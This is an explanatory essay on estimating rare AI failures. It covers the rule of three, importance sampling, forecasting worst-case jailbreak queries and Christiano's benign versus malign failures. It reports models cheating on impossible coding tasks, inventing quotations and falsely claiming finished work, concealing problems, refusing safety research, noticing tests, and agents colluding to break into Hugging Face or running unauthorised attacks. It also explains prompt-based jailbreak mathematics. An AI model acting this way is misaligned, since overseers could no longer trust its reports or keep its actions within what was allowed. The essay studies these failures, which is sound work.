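With a million equally likely inputs, the worst-case rate can be up to a million times the average, as it is in model A. To guarantee a worst-case rate below 1 per cent from the average alone, a developer would have to show that the average is below one in a hundred million. If the inputs were the 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, all equally likely, the average would have to be below 10⁻⁸², which no amount of ordinary testing could establish.

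### How small probabilities add up

The 63 per cent for model B comes from a short formula. If each response fails with probability p, it is acceptable with probability 1 − p. If n responses are independent, meaning that how one turns out has no bearing on the others, the probability that all n are acceptable is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case there is at least one failure, so

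probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For B, p = 0.01 and n = 100. A model that is ten times more reliable, with p = 0.001, reaches the same 63 per cent chance of at least one failure after 1,000 responses, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Popular products receive far more than ten times the traffic of a test, which more than offsets the tenfold gain in reliability.

This probability is easily confused with the expected number of failures, which is n × p. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. As the paper correctly states, the model would produce one harmful output a day on average. The probability of at least one on a given day is again about 63 per cent. About 37 per cent of days would have none, another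 37 per cent would have one, and the remaining 26 per cent would have two or more. The paper also approximates 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ as np, which equals 1 here, but that approximation holds only when np is well below 1.

Failures are often correlated, and then the formula no longer applies. Suppose a company's servers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of loading a faulty update each morning. If they do, all of that day's 1,000 responses fail, and otherwise none do. Each response still has a failure probability of 0.001, and the expected number of failures per day is still one, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 0.1 per cent, rather than the 63 per cent it would be if failures were independent. This is much worse for a company that can apologise for one bad answer a day but couldn't survive a thousand in one day, though it is better if even one failure would be a catastrophe.

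Repeating a single prompt produces a milder correlation. Suppose half of all prompts have q = 0 and half have q = 0.002, for an average of 0.001. Someone who sends 1,000 different random prompts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure, as before. Someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times has only a 43 per cent chance, because half the time she has picked a prompt that never works. If she can tell from the replies that the prompt isn't working, though, she will switch to another.

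The same thing happens across users. All copies of a language model have identical weights, so a prompt that works on one copy has the same chance of working on any other. A con man has to start afresh with each human clerk because clerks have different weak points.

### What a clean test supports

Run backwards, the formula shows how much testers can conclude from seeing no failures. Suppose they run n independent trials and every response is acceptable. If the true failure rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. They can ask how large p would have to be for such a clean run to be a 1-in-20 fluke:

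(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If testers see no failures in 3,000 trials, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.001, but nothing stronger. A model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would pass such a test 74 per cent of the time. A model with a rate just under one in 1,000 could also pass, and would then fail almost a thousand times a day if it received a million requests a day. In the invented case, the testers saw no dangerous help in 1,000 requests, so they can claim with the same confidence that its rate is below 0.003.

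Confirming a very low failure rate therefore takes a very large test. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a self-driving car company that decides one accident caused by its cars outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company must test the cars for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that they are worth putting on the road. By the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence takes 300 million miles without an accident. The same problem arose in one of the researchers' experiments, in which a simulated humanoid learned to stand. After training, it fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Even 300,000 random trials, more than were used to train it, would have had more than a 5 per cent chance of producing no falls.

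The rule also requires the trials to be independent and drawn from the distribution of inputs the model will receive in use, and whoever marks the responses must recognise failures. Testers can't take these conditions for granted. If a marker misses half of the failures, 3,000 trials with no recorded failures support only a failure rate below 0.002.

Even when all this holds, the rule applies only to the average. Suppose models A and B are each tested on 3,000 random inputs. B will fail about 30 times, and its chance of no failures is less than one in a trillion. A has a 99.7 per cent chance of passing every test. If it does, the testers will correctly conclude that its average failure rate is below 0.001, and the true rate is a thousand times lower. But the test will give them no sign that one input makes A fail every time.

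To estimate what a clean record in training implies about the model's later use, Hubinger starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on n acceptable responses. The probability of at least one failure in the next m responses is then m/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean trials, the chance of a failure is about 1 per cent in the next 30 responses, 50 per cent in the next 3,000 and 99.7 per cent in the next million. The starting assumption is pessimistic, because few developers think a 90 per cent failure rate is as likely as a 0.1 per cent one. A more optimistic assumption lowers the chance of failure, but a clean record is still reassuring only when the number of later responses is small compared with the number already observed.

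Hubinger worries more about the assumption that training and use look alike. If a model can distinguish them, for instance because its input contains a date, it could behave acceptably throughout training and differently afterwards. No number of failure-free trials in training would reveal this.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers have tried to do better than the rule of three by concentrating tests where failures are likely. The basic tool is *importance sampling*, which corrects the estimate for this uneven testing. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's traffic concerns chemistry, and testers suspect that nearly all the dangerous failures are there. In 1,000 random tests, only about ten would be on chemistry. So they make half of the tests chemistry questions, fifty times the normal share, and count each chemistry failure as one fiftieth of a failure. If five of the 500 chemistry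 tests fail, and none of the others do, the estimated average failure rate is 5 × (1/50) ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. The same number of random tests would most likely have found no failures.

In general, if testers draw x with probability T(x) instead of D(x), they weight each failure by D(x)/T(x). The estimated failure rate is then right on average for any T that gives some chance to every input that can fail. But a poor choice of T makes the estimate noisier, and if T almost never includes the inputs that fail, most test runs will underestimate the failure rate.

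It is hard to know where failures are likely before seeing any. Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used versions of an agent from earlier in its training, which fail often. They trained a predictor on those failures to estimate which starting conditions were dangerous, then tested the finished agent mostly on those conditions. In a driving simulator, this found a crash in about five drives, compared with about a thousand for random testing. With the humanoid, it took 33 attempts instead of 110,000. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent reliability, took 14 times fewer trials in the driving simulator and 34 times fewer with the humanoid.

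The speed also helped Uesato and colleagues choose between agents. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid by random testing, 36 never fell, so the test couldn't rank those 36. The guided method picked out a version that was more than three times as robust. The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent has developed a new kind of failure, learning from weaker agents isn't enough.

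Language models are harder to test this way, because text has no smooth equivalent of a starting posture. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a deliberately simple version of the problem. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and made each always choose its most probable next piece of text, so that q(x) was either 0 or 1. The goal was to estimate how often a random input would make the model produce a particular word or word fragment. They ran each model about four billion times to find the true probabilities, and picked targets between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

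Wu and Hilton tried two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the target and reweights the results. *Activation extrapolation* needs no triggering input. One version runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the numbers inside it just before it chooses a word. It then splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real records into about four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

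Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat random sampling. But Wu and Hilton describe a case in which searching must fail. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 binary digits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can treat the outputs as random and estimate that about one in 2²⁵⁶ inputs will give it. Testers might similarly learn that a model has dangerous inputs, and roughly how common they are, without being able to find one.

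This possibility motivates the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which supposes that a developer has a detector that can recognise catastrophic outputs but costs too much to run on every response. The developer could instead estimate the probability that the model will ever trigger the detector, and train the model to reduce that estimate. Wu and Hilton, who also worked at the Center, suggest using an input distribution wide enough to give some small probability to anything the model might meet. With such a distribution, a low enough average probability of failure would bound the worst case, but the developer would have to estimate probabilities far smaller than one in a billion.

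The experiments are far from that. Wu and Hilton built their inputs from independently chosen fragments, so the text was incoherent, and their target was a single fragment that a developer could filter out. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also points out that Wu and Hilton scored the methods after adjusting each one's estimates with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer facing an unknown risk wouldn't have.

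Parulekar and Liu proposed a scoring rule that needs no such correction. They also adapted splitting, an older method for estimating rare events, to work on the numbers inside a language model. Splitting defines stages on the way to the event, estimates the chance of reaching each stage from the one before, and multiplies those chances. Six stages with a one-in-ten chance each give one in a million, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each one-in-ten chance. When the score punished overestimates and underestimates about equally, their version did best on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When the score punished underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer who fears missing a catastrophe might therefore reasonably choose extrapolation, even though it is less accurate.

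In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used full-sized commercial models to study how a developer who has tested a few hundred or a few thousand queries can predict how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. They measured q(x) for each test query, even where the model nearly always refused, and tracked how the highest values grew with the number of queries. They found that the negative logarithm of the highest q(x) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. As a made-up example, suppose the worst query in 100 has q = 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has q = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A developer whose worst test query works once in 10,000 tries can therefore expect that one of 100,000 queries will work a tenth of the time.

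In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and forecast how likely the worst query was to draw out a particular harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they went from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. The researchers also computed the chance that at least one of n different queries succeeds, using the repeated-trial formula with a separate probability for each query: 1 − (1 − q(x₁))(1 − q(x₂))…(1 − q(xₙ)). This chance could be high even when no single query worked often.

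These forecasts cover the worst of n queries drawn from a fixed source, which is a much weaker notion of worst case than the worst query an attacker could build. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model's replies, or users whose habits change. They checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of queries they started from. The method also works only if danger rises gradually from one query to the next. It would fail on Model A, because in a sample of 1,000 inputs every q(x) would almost certainly be zero, leaving no trend to extend to the one input where q(x) is 1.

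Measuring q(x) for each query takes many samples, but Angell and colleagues found a method that needed 10 to 20 times fewer. They altered a model's internal activity to make a second version that complies more readily with harmful requests. They then collected this version's answers and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

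Angell and colleagues also showed how much testing a single answer per query can miss. They gave five small safety-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always used the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. For one request about spreading xenophobia, an innocent paraphrase with the same meaning raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

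A tester who had measured only the original wording would have been wrong by a factor of about 200,000. Angell and colleagues measured many wordings and used them to predict how bad the worst unseen wording would be. The predictions were good on held-out paraphrases of the same requests. The method needs access to a model's weights and uses another AI to judge harm, and they tried it only on small models answering one message at a time.

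### Good on average, acceptable everywhere

All these methods estimate either an average or the worst result in a random sample, which won't satisfy someone who wants safety on every input. Christiano, who defines alignment by what an AI is trying to do, has also proposed a compromise on how reliable the AI must be. He would require good performance only on average, and a much weaker standard, which he calls acceptability, on every input.

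For Hubinger, acceptability must be strong enough that people can be content with a model that is always acceptable and does well on average, but weak enough that requiring it everywhere doesn't make the model much harder to build. An honest mistake is acceptable, such as the wrong expense total in the invented case, and so is doing nothing useful. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* builds the same division into a formal model of training, which scores a system separately on its performance in use and its probability of causing a catastrophe in use. Good performance therefore can't make up for a high probability of catastrophe, as it could in a single average.

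In 2018 Christiano separated benign failures from malign ones. In a *benign* failure, the model does badly because it meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle. In a *malign* failure, it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. A pharmacist who misreads an unfamiliar label has failed benignly, while one who works out how to divert opioids without anyone noticing has failed malignly. Christiano wants to rule out malign failures on every input. He thinks ruling out every benign failure is probably impossible, and also unnecessary.

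Failures that Christiano calls "benign" can still do harm. He compares them to security holes, says they may serve an outside attacker, and accepts that they could be disastrous in a high-stakes setting. Under this division, a model that an attacker confuses into giving poison gas instructions has failed benignly. A model could therefore meet Christiano's demand on every input and still not be "aligned" in the worst-case sense. Since a refusal is always acceptable, a developer could add "never gives nerve agent instructions" to its own requirements for acceptable behavior, but it would then have to ensure that the model meets that requirement on every input too.

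He thinks malign failures are easier to exclude because they take skill, and training builds skill only in the parts of a model that do something on the training inputs. The parts that could produce a malign failure would therefore have to be active during training, when researchers who can see inside the model might notice them. A benign failure doesn't require any such parts. In a reply to *Worst case thinking in AI alignment*, a commenter suggests that "having your robot not deliberately murder you" is a sensible goal even in the worst case, though it isn't yet clear whether anyone can achieve it.

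Adversarial training uses a human or machine adversary to search for inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably. The RSA-2048 model shows why this isn't enough to enforce acceptability, since the adversary would have to factor the number to produce the bad input. Christiano proposes *relaxed adversarial training*, in which the adversary only has to supply a description of an input, called a *pseudo-input*, such as "a message that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description.

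The descriptions need limits, because every model would fail by definition if the adversary could submit "a message that would make the model want to kill everyone". Hubinger proposes weighting descriptions by likelihood instead of banning some of them. This method multiplies the probability that a described situation will arise in use by the probability that the model would behave unacceptably if it did, and penalises the model for the largest product the adversary can find. For example, if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will turn up, and the model would certainly misbehave if they did, the product is 0.001. Like an average, this worst-case measure gives very little weight to extremely unlikely situations.

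Someone still has to judge what a model would do on an input that nobody can produce, which requires a good understanding of the model's internal workings. Hubinger, like Christiano, expects the overseer to be a team of people and AI systems, built partly from the model being examined. If that model is already untrustworthy, the overseer may be too.

Christiano admits that the distinction between malign and benign failure is sometimes blurred. Suppose a system guesses what a person wants and then searches every possible plan for the one that best fits the guess. A slightly wrong guess is a benign error, but a powerful search will find plans that exploit the error, and the system will then competently pursue the wrong goal. He hopes that systems built to accept correction, rather than act on their best guess, will keep the two kinds of failure more distinct.

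Readers who replied to Christiano doubted that his methods could give a guarantee. One objected that adversarial training works only if the adversary finds every kind of failure, and that even if it did, nobody would have a strong argument that it had. The same reader thought that *verification*, proving that no input in a set leads to a failure, would fail because people can't write down precisely what they want the proof to cover. Christiano had suggested using a slower, trusted model in place of a written standard. The reader replied that a proof would have to consult this model far more often than training does, and that the ratio would get worse as the environment became more complex. Christiano answered that this needn't be so if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard, and the reader agreed that the number of consultations was not a clear obstruction. The reader also doubted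 that any tool for looking inside the model being checked could be guaranteed to reveal every possible failure in a form people understand.

Another critic rejected the division between performance and acceptability, arguing that on a large project, avoiding catastrophe depends on all the reasoning the AI does and can't be isolated and protected separately. If an AI made small bad decisions at random, a vote among several copies would remove most of them, as it does for model B. But an AI with a mistaken picture of the world will make many small bad decisions that err in the same direction. An overseer reviewing them one at a time might find each acceptable, so that q(x) was close to zero on every input, while the project as a whole went badly wrong.

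## How reliably models follow developer intent when nobody attacks them

The developer-intent sense covers only the inputs that a model typically meets, so it should be tested on ordinary work with no attacker involved. In November 2025, agarriga argued that models already pass this test. He sees models following developer intent more closely as developers train them harder and they get smarter. An older worry was that the opposite would happen, because reinforcement learning rewards a measurable proxy for what the developer wants, and an AI trained hard enough on a proxy would come to value things people don't.

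### Signs that models do what their developers want

In agarriga's view, prompting alone rarely makes a model dishonest unless the scenario hints that it ought to lie. In one experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, a model played a share trader. One colleague told it about a coming merger and warned of the risk of insider trading, and another said everyone was counting on it. The model bought 2,000 shares. He thinks the model took a hint, as a junior trader might when the boss wants something done but won't say so. Apollo could push the rate of misconduct close to 0 or 100 per cent by telling the model clearly how to behave.

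This defence shows a model obeying its imaginary managers rather than following developer intent, because the company that trained it presumably doesn't want it to break the law for a customer.

He also cites a 2025 experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who trained lie detectors on a model's internal activity and then penalised the model whenever the detectors fired. The share of lies fell from 25 to 5 per cent. The researchers never updated the detectors, yet the model didn't learn to fool them.

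*Reward hacking* means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a currency converter, and the tests check only three amounts. The model could write code that returns the three expected answers but can't convert any other amount. agarriga had expected reinforcement learning to produce far more reward hacking, and he thinks each release reduces it. He also reports that a model asked whether it is hacking answers that it is and that hacking is bad.

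Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, supports part of his case. Anthropic asked several models to write a filter for internal use, in a scenario that gave them a reason to weaken it secretly. Claude Opus 4.1 secretly weakened it 0.8 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.5 never did. An automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found no sign of consistent goals unrelated to the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent eight days testing an early version of Opus 4.5 and found no sabotage of safety research. It did find that the model often refused to take part in safety research it described as inappropriate or concerning, which Anthropic's safety researchers would not want either.

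Critics replied that good behaviour now is weak evidence about stronger models. They argued that an AI won't seek power until it can see how power would help, just as a chess program doesn't steer towards good endgames until it can tell which ones are good. agarriga answered that a chess program that could talk would talk constantly about winning. Current models write out their reasoning, and he says nobody has seen them plan a takeover in that reasoning. Other critics objected to his description of current models.

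### Invented quotations and impossible tasks

One reader gave ChatGPT a scanned PDF and asked for quotations. He said the passages it supplied were entirely made up, and when he insisted on real ones, it made up more. When agarriga tried the same file, the free version immediately reported that it couldn't read the scan. The paid version gave him a short quotation and disclosed the problem only when he asked for a longer one. With a setting that makes the model reason for longer, the quotations were genuine, but the model had found them on the web and didn't disclose that it couldn't read the file. agarriga conceded that the example had changed his mind a little.

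The same reader described agents that spend more than five minutes failing at a hard programming task and then announce that the feature works. In fact, they have left a function empty or used dummy data where the program was supposed to fetch real data. Others in the discussion said their models rarely lied to them.

Anthropic saw similar behaviour in partly trained versions of Opus 4.5, which sometimes claimed to have used tools that had failed, or declared a program finished because some of the tests had passed. They also invented content, especially when a simulated user seemed to expect them to see an input that was missing, much like the reader's unreadable PDF. So the problem isn't limited to one user, though these examples don't show how common it is.

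Another critic wrote that Opus 4.5 cheats on impossible tasks 35 per cent of the time even when instructed not to, and the system card confirms the figure. Anthropic gave the model programming tasks designed to be impossible and let it continue until it gave up or cheated. With minimal instructions, it cheated 55 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 35 per cent when Anthropic asked for a general solution, forbade writing the tests' expected answers into the code, and twice asked the model to say if the task was unreasonable. agarriga had concluded from the trading experiment that models stop misbehaving once it is clear that they aren't supposed to, but here clear instructions removed only about a third of the cheating.

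Later models do better on some versions of this test. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 2026 figures for that model and Claude Opus 4.6. The technology site All Things How gives 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Cheating on impossible coding tasks, no instruction against it | With an instruction against it |
|---|---|---|
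| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The Opus models broadly fit agarriga's claim that newer releases cheat less, although Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.5 under the instruction. The 2025 and 2026 figures may not be strictly comparable. *Reward Hacking* describes Mythos Preview's rates as lower than any previous model's, which can't be true if Haiku 4.5's 30 per cent comes from the same test. Either Anthropic changed the tasks or the comparison leaves some models out.

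An instruction can also fail completely. *Reward Hacking* reports that, on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction (31.6 per cent) than without it (24 per cent). The same instruction cut Mythos Preview's cheating from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a newer model, reports "no new concerning alignment properties", but that only compares it with earlier models and doesn't measure how often any failure occurs.

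Anthropic chose tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so none of the rates in the table is an average failure rate. On solvable tasks chosen because earlier models had often cheated on them, Opus 4.5 cheated 0 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 cheated 1 per cent of the time on a sample of its training tasks. To estimate a rate in ordinary use from the 35 per cent figure, we would need to know how often users unknowingly ask for the impossible.

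Suppose 2 per cent of a software firm's requests are impossible as written, and the model fakes solutions to 35 per cent of those but never cheats on the others. It will then fake seven solutions in every 1,000 requests (0.02 × 0.35). If only one request in 10,000 is impossible, the rate falls to about one in 29,000. This may partly explain why people describe the same models so differently. Someone who gives an agent long, vague programming jobs will set it an impossible task far more often than someone who asks a chatbot about history.

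### A lapse of competence or of intent

Observers who agree about what the model did with the PDF can still disagree about why. One reader saw no need to call it lying. He pointed out that when a model invents the output of a weather service, it writes something that looks like a forecast. An invented quotation will likewise look like what the user wanted, whether or not anything in the model aims to deceive.

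The reader who had supplied the PDF replied that the model must have known it couldn't read the file. He predicted that its private reasoning would show it noticing the problem, trying other methods and finally just giving an answer. In the later attempt with the same file, the reasoning was visible and partly matched his prediction. The model tried to extract the text, failed and looked for another copy, but mentioned none of this in its reply. However, it had found genuine quotations, so the later attempt is evidence that a model can conceal a difficulty, not that it knowingly invented the earlier passages.

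A third reader suggested something between confusion and deceit. A model may produce whatever sounds good to the person rating it, without tracking whether it is true. Similarly, a small child who says "No!" when asked about missing cookies may have no concept of truth yet, only a sense of which answer postpones trouble. The difference matters for predicting how better models will behave, because greater ability should reduce confusion but would make deliberate deceit harder to catch.

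Opus 4.7 cheated 45 per cent of the time without the instruction and 12.5 per cent of the time with it. The tasks were equally impossible in both versions, so a lack of programming skill can't explain the difference. In many cases the model could have stopped and reported the problem, but it did so only when told to. The difference could still be called a misunderstanding, because "make the tests pass" might be meant literally, and Anthropic says many of the tasks are extremely under-specified. The cheating that remains under the instruction is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, since the prompt states what the user wants. Anthropic describes Opus 4.5's 35 per cent rate as a sign that the model was less willing to accept correction than related models.

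A correct answer can be just as hard to interpret. During training, Opus 4.5 argued for option F on an ambiguous visual puzzle, kept writing E, asked in capital letters what was wrong with it, and settled on E. The training data expected E, so anyone who checked only the final letter would have marked it right. In more typical cases, where the model reasoned confidently to one answer and then gave another, Anthropic thinks it had probably recognised the problem and recalled the official solution.

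People sometimes disagree about whether the model failed. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi discusses a simulated customer service task in which company policy forbade a change the customer wanted, but the model found an indirect route that the wording allowed. The benchmark scored this as a failure, while Anthropic praised it in its announcement as creative problem solving and added that in other contexts it could count as reward hacking. When the testers spelled out that the policy was meant to block every route, the model stopped using the loophole. Apparently, it had followed the policy as written, but the wording hadn't fully stated what the company meant.

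Guest and colleagues define alignment by what a system does, so on their view an invented quotation makes a model less aligned whatever the cause. Under Christiano's definition, the quotation counts as misalignment only if the model wasn't trying to give the user what he wanted. agarriga uses Christiano's narrower definition, so he can treat many of these failures as reliability problems. But he needs some way to tell an honest mistake from a convenient one, or no amount of bad behaviour could count against his view.

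### Failures that an average hides

The loophole case was awkward because the company wanted both a satisfied customer and an intact policy, and those aims conflicted. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that average scores hide failures on cases like this. Their "edge" cases are requests where aims conflict, people with a legitimate stake disagree, or the model lacks information it needs. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and a later revision describes a small pilot.

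The researchers wrote outlines for difficult requests, had language models turn most of them into prompts, and then screened the prompts by hand. The remaining 91 prompts look like ordinary office work. In one, a film's records need an "initial exhibition date", but the film had a festival premiere, a cinema run, an online event and a streaming release, so the model should ask which date is meant. In another, a clinic's compliance officer wants the fastest way to check whether a contractor's spreadsheet exposed a patient's address, and the model should check what the officer is authorised to see.

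Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-12B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash each answered every prompt, and other language models judged the 364 answers. Only 13.7 per cent of the answers recognised the difficulty and handled it properly, or 27.2 per cent counting partial successes. Gemini-2.5-Flash picked the date of an online event without asking. It also told a compliance officer to search the files and activity logs personally, which gave a quick answer but widened access to private data. It did well on a park redesign that 85 per cent of residents supported, recommending changes to protect elderly and disabled people whom the plan would have excluded.

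Bao and colleagues present the pilot as a demonstration, not an estimate for ordinary traffic. They made the prompts difficult on purpose and discarded some that were too obvious. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. When three researchers marked 50 of the answers, their majority verdict matched the AI judge's 84 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent on prompts with missing information, where the AI judges were more lenient. The marking scheme also reflects the researchers' own idea of good conduct. A developer might reasonably prefer an assistant that fills in a likely date and notes the doubt, so an answer that gets a failing mark may still follow developer intent.

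They first attribute such failures to training that reduces several aims to one number. Suppose a developer scores answers from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and for safety, then adds the two scores with weights w and 1 − w. A security engineer asks for code that probes a system for weaknesses. Full compliance scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, refusal scores 0 and 10, and a careful answer that first checks her authorisation scores 4 and 4. The weighted totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, either compliance or refusal totals at least 5, so training never favours the careful answer. Only the careful answer would meet a rule requiring at least 3 on both aims.

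This applies only where developers add up separate scores. If raters compare whole answers, they can prefer the careful one. Bao and colleagues reply that raters who see a single exchange tend to reward a confident answer over a question. Combining many raters' opinions also loses information. If 85 of 100 raters like blunt advice and 15 find it harmful, a majority label records only that blunt advice is better. If the raters split 55 to 45, the developer may discard the example as noise, so the model never trains on it.

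Averaged test scores can hide the same failures. The pilot shows that these models handled such requests badly. The explanation about training is plausible, but the pilot can't confirm that averaging was the cause, because it doesn't compare models trained in different ways.

### Agents that went beyond their authorised scope

In 2026, the consequences of models misbehaving without being attacked became much larger. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI attributed a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July to its own agents. The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills, and nobody had used a hostile prompt to turn them against Hugging Face.

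METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published its own account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that their actions seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

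That motive makes the incident look like reward hacking on a huge scale. There is no sign that the agents had a goal beyond the test, which fits agarriga's view that models have no grand plans of their own. But OpenAI plainly didn't want its agents to break into another company, and lack of skill can't explain why they did. An agent trying to follow OpenAI's intent would at least have stopped to ask whether a real company's systems were part of the exercise.

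The 58 per cent figure (700 of 1,200 agents) isn't the probability that an agent will break into a company, because the agents were sharing messages and one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others. Statistically, the incident is closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones. It also happened in an evaluation of hacking skills rather than during work for a customer.

AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the model's authorised scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. OpenAI shelved the planned release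 of GPT-6.1 Astra because of a related weakness, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

The 29.2 per cent counts completed attacks, so it depends on both how often a model attempts an attack and how often it succeeds. If Sol attempted just as many attacks but usually failed, the more than fourfold rise would reflect greater skill, not a greater tendency to stray. AISI also ran the test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous activity, switched off. This is the right way to test the model itself, but customers use it with the filters on.

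*Section 4a* of the online summary of the Mythos Preview system card reports that Anthropic considered the model its best-aligned so far by a wide margin, but also probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The model acted against Anthropic's wishes less often than its predecessors, but its greater skill meant it could do more damage when it did.

A test like AISI's estimates how often a model fails once it is in a tempting situation. As with the impossible tasks, the failure rate in ordinary use also depends on how often such situations arise, and most office work offers no opportunity for a supply-chain attack. The test's estimate may also be wrong if models behave differently when they suspect a test. When AISI examined Opus 4.5, the model mentioned that it might be under test in 12.7 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. The frequency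 of tempting situations can also change. One reader who considers current models "aligned enough" under close human supervision expects strange and misleading material to become common in their inputs as people hand more work to agents and agents read more of what other agents have written.

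## How models hold up under attack, and whether a guarantee is possible

A model's record on ordinary work is a poor guide to how it will behave when someone tries to make it fail. Attackers choose their inputs, so they care about the worst-case failure rate. One argument that this rate must be high is mathematical and doesn't depend on attacking any particular model.

### How a prompt can bring out a rare behaviour

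In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) set out to prove that training a model so that it rarely misbehaves can't protect it from hostile prompts. They treat the model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components and calculate how a prompt shifts the balance between them.

Suppose a courteous writer and a rude one anonymously share a newspaper's advice column, and the rude one writes only one column in a million. A reader should expect courtesy. But if a column starts with eight insults, she should expect a ninth, because the courteous writer would hardly ever begin that way. A language model makes a similar adjustment because it learns to predict how a text continues. An attacker can exploit this by writing the eight insults and having the model continue the text.

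In symbols, the model's probability distribution over texts is

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is the bad component, P₊ is the good one, and α is the bad component's weight before anyone has typed anything. After a prompt s, the odds that the text comes from the bad component are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

The odds that the writer is the rude one rather than the courteous one start at about a million to one against. If every insult is ten times as probable from the rude writer as from the courteous one, each insult multiplies these odds by ten. They are even after six insults and 100 to 1 in favour after eight.

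To make this general, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. Let β be a lower limit on how much each further sentence from the bad component adds, on average, to the natural logarithm of the odds. Let γ, a number below zero, be a ceiling on the bad component's average score after any prompt. Then for any small positive number ε, some prompt of

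(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

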